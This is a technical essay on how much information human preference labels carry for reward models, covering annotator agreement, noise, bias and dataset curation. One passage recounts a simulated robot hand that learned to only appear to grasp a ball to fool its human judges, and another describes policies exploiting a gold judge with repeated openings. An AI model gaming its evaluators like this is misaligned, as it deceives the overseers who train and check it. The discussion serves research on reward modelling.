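People disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices, while a single model used as a judge is much more consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a simulator for RLHF research, shows that this difference can change an experiment's results. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). But when the researchers trained on that prompt's labels, they saw no over-optimisation, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels, over-optimisation appeared and PPO did better than best-of-1,024.

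Human judges were less consistent than GPT-4. A new human verdict differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. To reproduce the human pattern, *AlpacaFarm* used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Random error cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, because Gao and colleagues saw it with noiseless labels. But Gao's proxies were much smaller than the gold model, whereas *AlpacaFarm*'s reward models started from a 7-billion-parameter language model. An experiment with a consistent judge and a strong proxy may therefore make a dataset look safer to optimise against than it would be with human labels.

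Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not mistakes that judges share. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand from the early work on human feedback, which learned to fool the people judging its video clips by positioning itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Ten times as many labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. A gold-model experiment cannot detect this problem because it defines the judge's preferences as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

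A gold model can also be unreliable on the responses that a search finds. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. The smaller judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the human-written stories, but the gold judge rated policies trained with the judges that answered immediately higher in seven of eight set-ups.

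When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the immediate-answer judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance. In one set-up, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories for only one prompt at a time, so it could not detect the repetition, which a person reading several of the stories would have noticed.

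People's standards also change, while a frozen gold model applies the same standard to every label. Annotators may become harder to please as they see better responses, and a developer may rewrite the guidelines after users complain. Some older comparisons then record preferences the developer no longer wants. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, all M comparisons describe the same fixed preferences, so a real project that has changed its standards has fewer useful comparisons than the total it collected.

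## How much information a human label carries

Some of the human disagreement missing from gold-model experiments is random, which increases the number of labels a reward model needs. Other kinds of disagreement remain no matter how many labels a developer buys.

### How often people agree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people chose the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25% agreement. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but agreed with hired workers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Stiennon and colleagues had workers compare pairs of responses, and gave them paid training and regular feedback. Those workers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs and with one another on 72%, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

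Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators, who did not take the screening test that the first group took. Annotators in the second group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the first group. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the quality of their writing, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

Agreement varies widely around these averages. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, it ran from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best workers on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the pairs agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement was probably about points that one person had overlooked.

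Agreement has not clearly improved since. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of responses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators chose among four labels, all three gave the same label to 39% of samples, and two of the three did for another 53%. Any two annotators therefore agreed 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five annotators, who were unanimous on only about a quarter of conversation turns, but unanimity becomes rarer with more judges.

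Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.93 on evidence selection but only 0.51 on whether statements were factually correct, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper suggests that clinicians' different backgrounds affect even their judgements of fact.

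People are not always consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers that used their personal information with answers that did not. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. With so few pairs, the overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

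### What random error costs

Suppose that 70% of people would prefer response A if everyone judged carefully, but that each label has a probability p of coming out the wrong way round. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is 60% if p is 25%. In general, error shrinks the distance between a preference and 50% by a factor of 1 − 2p. The number of votes needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of that distance, so random error multiplies it by:

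1 / (1 − 2p)²

When 25% of labels are wrong, the observed preference is half as far from 50%, so detecting it takes four times as many labels. Under the simple voting formula, it takes 38 votes to detect a 70% preference and 150 to detect a 60% one.

If all disagreement is random error, p can be inferred from how often labels agree. Two labels on the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A equals (1 − p)² + p². Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2p)², so the multiplier is 1/(2A − 1).

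| Labels that come out wrong | Agreement between two labels | Labels needed, relative to no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 73% | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 62.5% | 4 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times |

By this calculation, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators roughly doubles the number of labels needed, and raising agreement from 63% to 73% would cut that number by 43%.

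Many papers report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, like the medical study's measure. When annotators choose each of two options equally often, kappa equals 2A − 1, so the multiplier is one divided by kappa. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. If random error explained the whole difference, the arts would need about 45% more labels for the same precision.

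The multiplier applies to detecting a preference on a single pair. Shen and colleagues' experiments with deliberately flipped labels provide some evidence on how far it also applies to whole reward models. If it does, an error rate that quadruples the labels needed would probably lower accuracy by about two points, because the learning curves rise by about one point per doubling of the data.

Disagreement also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach, though the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. The paper on research reports treats its experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. This bound is correct if the experts always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. But if every pair were equally clear, 83% of experts would favour the same response in each, and a perfect model would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of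 the time. The paper's model scored 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

### A second label or a new pair

A developer can reduce random error by having each pair judged twice and dropping the pairs whose labels differ. At 73% agreement, this removes 27% of the pairs and cuts the share of wrong labels from 16% to 3.5%. By the same reasoning as before, each pair judged twice is then worth 1/A pairs judged once, where A is the agreement rate. That is 1.37 pairs, compared with 2 if the second judgment had been used on a new pair.

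Taking a majority vote of three labels on one pair also gives less information than labelling three pairs once each. At 73% agreement, the vote is worth 1.6 pairs with one label each, and it is never worth more than 2.25, even when labels are almost pure noise.

A second label is worthwhile only when new pairs are expensive. Suppose that obtaining a new pair costs as much as c judgements. Judging each pair twice is then the better use of money if:

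c > (2A − 1) / (1 − A)

The threshold is 1.7 judgements at 73% agreement and 0.7 at 62.5%. A language model can write two responses to an existing prompt for almost no money, so a developer with plenty of prompts should usually collect one label per pair. If a doctor spends 20 minutes writing each case and another doctor takes 10 minutes to judge the answers, c is 2, which is above both thresholds, so a second judgement is worth buying.

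In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan and Lipton (2017) reach a similar conclusion for classification. They prove that, on a fixed budget, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times when the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Their algorithm estimates each worker's quality from single labels, and they confirmed its benefits on two image datasets.

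Stiennon and colleagues' data fit the calculation well. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if errors were independent. They still collected only one label for most pairs so they could label more pairs. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was better than leaving them out.

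Measuring the error rate requires some repeated labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match, which doesn't require an expert to supply the correct answer. Repetition is also more useful for testing models than for training them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, with a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible than spreading the ratings over more items.

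Collecting repeated labels and keeping those that agree most can also make a dataset look more consistent than its annotators were. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most, which raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 after similar filtering, which also removed pairs with large remaining disagreements. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three always agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement from random labels. The effect is weaker on the finer scales that Nvidia used, but the filtered kappas still can't be compared with agreement among unfiltered labels.

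### Stable differences between people

Some people disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a response with a safety warning and 40% always prefer the one without. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 0.4, the same gap it would give two responses that everyone finds almost equally good. More labels make the estimate of this gap more precise, but the reward model still ranks the wrong response higher for 40% of users.

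The result is worse if the annotators differ from the users. If only 30% of annotators like the warning but most users do, more labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong preference. Of the 21 workers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, none was 60 or older and about 85% had a degree.

Experts can differ widely in their ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

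The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether responses were clear enough about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a score of 2 on this scale. Of the 170 responses that a colleague scored 4, this psychiatrist scored 163 a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

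Comparisons would remove part of this disagreement, because a rater who gives everything a low score can still choose the same response from a pair as a generous colleague. But the psychiatrists also applied different criteria, so they would still disagree about a pair in which only one response includes the explicit reminder. Averaging their scores gives a standard that none of them holds. The study shows that such conflicts exist among experts, but three raters are too few to show how common they are.

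A developer can separate stable differences between annotators from random error by having annotators judge some pairs twice and having others judge the same pairs. If annotators repeated their own choices 90% of the time but matched each other's only 73% of the time, most of their disagreement would come from stable differences. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, so their data don't allow this comparison.

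### Errors that lean the same way

Collecting more labels cancels out random errors only if the errors are equally likely in both directions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, someone gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six.

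The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careless clicking could explain part of the lower ratings, since a random error on a prompt that deserves 90 can lower the rating much more than it can raise it. Whatever the cause, collecting more ratings from the same people would not correct this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, and they leave open whether removing such people improves reward models. These results come from ratings, and comparisons may be more stable.

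Annotators can also share a bias towards a feature such as length or formatting. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.3 on the score scale, but B's headings raise its apparent score by 0.5. People then choose B 55% of the time, and the 600 votes that reliably detect a 55% preference will reliably favour the wrong response. High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out this error, because people who share a bias agree more often.

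It can be hard to decide what counts as a bias. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, workers rated the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the summaries that came with the articles 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length cut their rating to 5.68, so length accounted for about four fifths of the gap. But a longer summary can cover more of the article, which is a legitimate reason to prefer it.

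In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences. But when asked which annotator they preferred overall, 44% chose the AI and 23% chose the human. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure.

Instructions may reduce such biases. Nvidia told its annotators to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style. This is weak evidence by itself, because people don't always know what influenced them. But the style adjustment in *WorldPM* provides further evidence, since it made little difference on HelpSteer2.

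### Close pairs and hidden differences

An even split between two responses normally suggests that they are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the split can also come from a large difference that people fail to notice. For example, two fluent medical answers may differ only in that one recommends a dangerous dose. Xing adds attention to the Bradley-Terry model:

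ln(P / (1 − P)) = default + b × d

P is the share of people who choose A over B, and the left-hand side is the log odds. The true gap, d, is the difference between the scores people would give A and B after considering everything relevant. Attention, b, measures how much of that gap affects their choice. The default covers influences unrelated to the true gap, such as the order of the responses or their formatting. With no default and b = 1, the equation is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

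| Pair | True gap d | Attention b | Default | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal responses | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| Large but hidden difference | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 55% |
| Equal responses, A better formatted | 0 | Any | 0.2 | 55% |

Xing proves that choices alone cannot distinguish these cases without further assumptions, no matter how many choices the developer collects or how it analyses them. A standard reward model treats all three pairs as nearly equal.

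With no default, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/(b²d²). To keep the chance of a wrong answer below α, a developer needs at least:

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (b²d²)

For the hidden difference in the table and a 5% chance of error, this gives a minimum of 81 labels, but a majority vote would take about 270. If people paid full attention, 88% would choose A and three votes would be enough.

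Careful judgements can therefore save work even when they are slow. If extra time doubles attention, the number of labels needed falls to a quarter, so total working time falls even if each label takes three times as long. Tools that help annotators find mistakes can save work for the same reason.

If attention were the same for every pair, it would shrink all the score gaps equally and leave the ranking unchanged. When attention varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The differences between B and C are fairly easy to see, perhaps because the two are worded alike except for C's mistake. The differences between A and each of the others are harder to see. The figures below use one choice of scale.

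| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B with C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If A were 0.1 above B and B were 0.5 above C, A would have to be 0.6 above C, but the votes put it only 0.1 above. Training has to compromise. If C's score is fixed at 0 and people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit approximately minimises:

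(A − B − 0.1)² + (A − 0.1)² + (B − 0.5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2A − B = 0.2 and 2B − A = 0.4, so A ≈ 0.27 and B ≈ 0.33, and the reward model ranks B first. B scores higher because people easily see its win over C but barely notice A's larger win. Collecting more labels only brings the scores closer to these wrong values.

The reversal requires large differences in attention. If the other two log odds stay at 0.1, B overtakes A only when the log odds for B over C exceed 0.3. Real reward models also share information across many responses, which could reduce or spread the error.

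### Votes, response times and gaze

Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. In votes simulated from those scores, chance alone left 2.5% unexplained on average, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached 4.2%.

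In practice, using scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and less than half of that remained after a rough correction for chance. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer statistically significant. The votes also combine many users and prompts, which can create the same pattern even if users are paying attention. The study therefore gives only weak support to the attention theory. It also compares whole models, so it can't show how often people miss a flaw in a single response.

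A second dataset, from an earlier experiment by other researchers, measures attention more directly. In it, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, while their response times and eye movements were recorded. The true gap was known for every pair. The same gap affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as much as the least sensitive participant's. Under the 1/(b²d²) rule, the least sensitive participant would need to give 36 times as many labels as the most sensitive to convey the same information about a small gap.

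A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their odds of choosing it were 2.5 times higher, about the same increase as for a one-step improvement in its angle. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

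Judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers, and the experiment did not include flaws that people could overlook. Response times may still help developers identify close pairs if the timing covers only the decision, unlike the MultiPref times that Kaufmann and colleagues tested.

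## Small careful datasets against large loose ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully checked comparisons or many hasty ones. The usual advice is to put quality first, and quality includes at least four things: correct labels, prompts like those the model will receive, enough contrast between the two responses, and a wide range of subjects. Two datasets usually differ in all four as well as in size, so when a small dataset beats a large one, the result alone doesn't show which difference mattered.

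### Four public datasets

In 2024, Shen and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of preference datasets, using HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. Their reward models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters and started from language models that are now several generations old.

The benefit of more data depended on the dataset. Each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by 2.4 to 4.7 points, the largest gain among the four datasets. Reward models needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling.

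On RewardBench, an outside test, how well a dataset matched the test mattered more than how large it was. Adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF did best on safety questions at every size, but UltraFeedback did best on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning.

### Why accuracy can hide wrong labels

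Shen and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 30% of training pairs. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and the paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

A reward model with 70% accuracy that keeps 95% of it drops to 66.5%. If each doubling of the data adds one point, recovering those 3.5 points would take about 11 times as much data. At a 30% error rate, the noise multiplier for a single pair is 6.25, or about 2.6 doublings. PKU-SafeRLHF has a steeper learning curve, so 2.6 doublings would add 6 to 12 points there. This roughly matches the actual losses, which were 6% to 15% of peak accuracy. The multiplier therefore seems to be a reasonable guide for whole reward models, at least when errors are random.

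Accuracy misses much of the damage from flipped labels because it measures only which response scores higher. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B. If 30% of the labels are flipped, 66% will favour A. The reward model can still rank A first, but the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues found that their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels.

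Close pairs are the most vulnerable to noisy labels. A 60% preference becomes 54%, which is a reward gap of only 0.16. Clear pairs can keep average accuracy high even as the reward model loses the ability to tell two good responses apart, which it needs late in policy training.

Calibration error can also hide the damage from flipped labels. When 30% of UltraFeedback's labels were flipped, expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been overconfident and the noise made its predictions less confident. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would be useless, yet it would have no calibration error under this test. The Bradley-Terry loss does reveal the damage, rising from 0.33 to 0.48 on clean labels in the example above.

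Random flips also do less harm than systematic errors. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that error rates vary from pair to pair, whereas many standard methods for noisy labels assume a single rate. If annotators make most of their mistakes on long, polished answers, the reward model can learn to make the same mistakes.

### Filtering 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked on a much larger scale. Their team at the company Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, most containing text that language models had written. The team then filtered the pairs in two stages. The first stage began with 80,000 pairs and worked as follows:

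1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and how to judge it.
2. Annotators corrected these descriptions and judged the pairs. They had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The results were the "gold" labels.
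3. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled "silver" pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
4. A program searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had found difficult. It retrieved up to eight for each wrong prediction, but only one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence.
5. Several language models judged the new pairs, with similar gold pairs and their human labels in the prompt. Their pooled verdicts became new silver labels.

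The team repeated this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on human-verified pairs alone, then kept a public pair if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the filtering mattered by training reward models on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks during the first stage.

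| Training data | Seed data | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage did not improve the reward model over the seed model. With filtering, scores kept rising, and the largest gains came in the second stage, when the team added the most data.

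An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 1.8% of the filtered collection, or about 290,000 pairs, outperformed the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those pairs came from a pool that the whole filtering process had already improved, so a developer could not reproduce the result by buying just any 290,000 careful labels, or by paying for only 290,000 judgements.

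The human work was nevertheless modest. Liu and colleagues say people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total closer to 100,000. At the reported price of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000, excluding computing.

The higher-scoring reward model also produced a better policy. Liu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised that average to 40.9 with their new reward model and to 34.4 with their earlier 27-billion-parameter one.

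### What the annotators contributed

Liu and colleagues examined one round of the first stage more closely. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9.

The benefit of human labelling depended heavily on how the annotators worked. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

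| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement may not be real. The 3.2-point gain is much harder to explain that way, but it came from people and AI tools together, so it doesn't measure what people contribute on their own.

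Annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. Their results are therefore better evidence about correcting mistakes than about representing people who disagree.

### Removing, flipping or down-weighting labels

Flipping suspect labels helped Liu and colleagues, but it often does harm. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four datasets. The most successful method removed a pair if most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. Yeh and Li then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining pairs with DPO. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's responses.

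| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing comparisons improved results on all four datasets, while flipping their labels gave worse results than no cleaning on three. On HelpSteer2, which Nvidia had already filtered heavily, 8 of the 13 cleaning methods lowered the score. The scores came from a reward model, which may favor some of the same responses as the reward models used for cleaning.

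A simple calculation suggests when flipping should help. Suppose most labels in a dataset are right with probability a, and a developer adds a small group that are right with probability c. The average lead of right over wrong labels grows in proportion to 2c − 1 for each added label, but each one also adds random error. In the voting model, the added labels help only if:

2c − 1 > (2a − 1) / 2

Liu and colleagues asked people to check labels that different filters had kept or flipped. With two older reward models, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the flipped ones. The second figure is just below the 60.5% that the formula requires, so flipping would be slightly harmful. With the two reward models from the new process, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, and the required figure for flipped labels was only 68%. A developer should therefore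 have people check a sample of flipped labels before training on them.

Developers can also keep every comparison but give some less influence. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned a weight for each of 155,577 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They trained a reward model, calculated how a small change in each comparison's weight would affect the model's loss on a trusted set, adjusted the weights and repeated these steps.

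Weighting the training pairs using 6,796 trusted comparisons in science, mathematics and code cut the loss on other comparisons of the same kind by 15%, to 0.578. The best method that removed pairs reached 0.619. The 15% cut implies a loss of about 0.68 with equal weights, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. The small reward model, with half a billion parameters, had therefore learned almost nothing about these specialist questions from more than 150,000 ordinary votes. The dataset stayed the same size, so the improvement came entirely from how the training used it. A low weight can mean either a wrong label or an irrelevant prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

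Estimates of how many labels are wrong have the same problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) classes 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset of Reddit votes, as noisy, but only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. If 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, 10,000 of its labels would be only about as useful as 20 perfect ones. Yet when Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs from each, SHP gave the more accurate reward model, so many of its "noisy" labels must carry useful information. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise found many pairs in open datasets where a separate reward model disagreed with the label, but such disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

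### The HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is often cited as evidence that small, careful datasets are better. The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately on four datasets and tested each version on RewardBench. The version trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, scored 88.8%. The versions trained on the other datasets scored 79.1% with the volunteer-made Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% with HH-RLHF, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response.

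The extra care is only one possible reason, since HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and responses from stronger models. *HelpSteer2* attributes part of the result to training on ratings of five separate qualities instead of simple preferences. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs from each version, HelpSteer2 led its predecessor on RewardBench by only 5 points, compared with 23 in Nvidia's test. On an optional part of the benchmark, drawn from older preference datasets, HelpSteer2 scored lowest of the four datasets Nvidia tested, at 66.5%, and HH-RLHF scored highest, at 68.8%.

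HelpSteer2 also took more work than its size suggests. Nvidia and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations. If three ratings remained for each of the 21,362 responses, annotators must have produced around 128,000 ratings, equivalent to judging 64,000 pairs. Measured by human work, HelpSteer2 is less than half the size of Anthropic's early dataset, rather than a fifteenth.

HelpSteer3 contains 40,476 pairs covering general requests, STEM, code, and 13 languages other than English. Nvidia recruited people with relevant degrees, programming experience or language skills for the specialist parts. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of the dataset and on older datasets. They tested the results on RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, and JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions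 with known answers.

| Training data | Pairs, including ties | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork's earlier dataset | About 80,000 | 73.6% | 64.9% |

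A reward model trained on the 4,918 STEM pairs did as well as one trained on the entire dataset. Combining all the parts even lowered the scores, probably because annotators had applied different standards for a good answer, which makes variety less useful. The reward model trained on the English parts was much more influenced by response length than the one trained on other languages.

Training on code alone gave poor results on the benchmarks' code questions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their annotators also judged comments and coding style, while the benchmarks tested only whether the code was correct. The labels may therefore have been accurate but unsuited to these benchmarks.

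The ranking changed again when Wang and colleagues trained policies with the reward models. The reward model trained on other languages had the best RM-Bench score but produced the weakest policy, which scored 69.8% on Arena-Hard. The English one produced a policy that scored 87.0%, and an older reward model with just 70.7% on RM-Bench produced one that scored 80.7%.

### Contrast between responses

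A pair with a correct label and a relevant prompt can still add little to training. Pukdee and colleagues used artificial preferences to isolate the effect of contrast, the gap between two responses' scores. They kept the order of 16 responses the same but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose substantially with small datasets, especially on the closest pairs, and the advantage shrank as they added comparisons.

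Too much contrast can also be harmful, because it reduces connectivity. Accuracy fell when Pukdee and colleagues drew the rejected responses almost entirely from either the worst or the best available.

Choosing responses that differ in wording is a poor substitute for choosing responses that differ in quality. Shen and colleagues found that pairs with dissimilar text often helped their 350-million-parameter reward model more than the same number of random pairs, but made little difference to the larger models. Prompt quality also matters, because poor instructions rarely produce a strong response, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues, and the preferred response may be only the less bad of the two.

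### What more data still adds

Filtering works only with a large pool of pairs. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model passed the old record with 290,000 pairs, but it scored 12 points higher when trained on all 26 million. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million they had set aside raised its score by almost another 3 points. These gains came mainly from a large supply of cheap pairs that a much smaller number of human labels had helped to sort.

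More data also helps when its labels match the intended use. Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on 55,000 and 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The model trained on more votes was better at predicting other Arena votes (69.4% against 67.1%), and no other public dataset they tested did as well. Its average over seven benchmarks was slightly lower (61.7% against 62.5%). A developer who wants to predict what Arena's visitors like should collect more of their votes, even if doing so doesn't raise the average on general benchmarks.

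Adding unrelated data doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues combined all the public datasets they had collected, the average score was 68.9%, below the 69.4% from the best single dataset. But uncurated data can keep helping at large scale. In *WorldPM*, scores on adversarial tests kept improving up to 15 million forum pairs.

A larger dataset can also compensate for random mistakes. The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts the same rate of improvement with noisy labels as with clean ones, but only once the dataset is larger. If careful checking would cost several times as much per label and the errors are truly random, buying more unchecked labels may be better.

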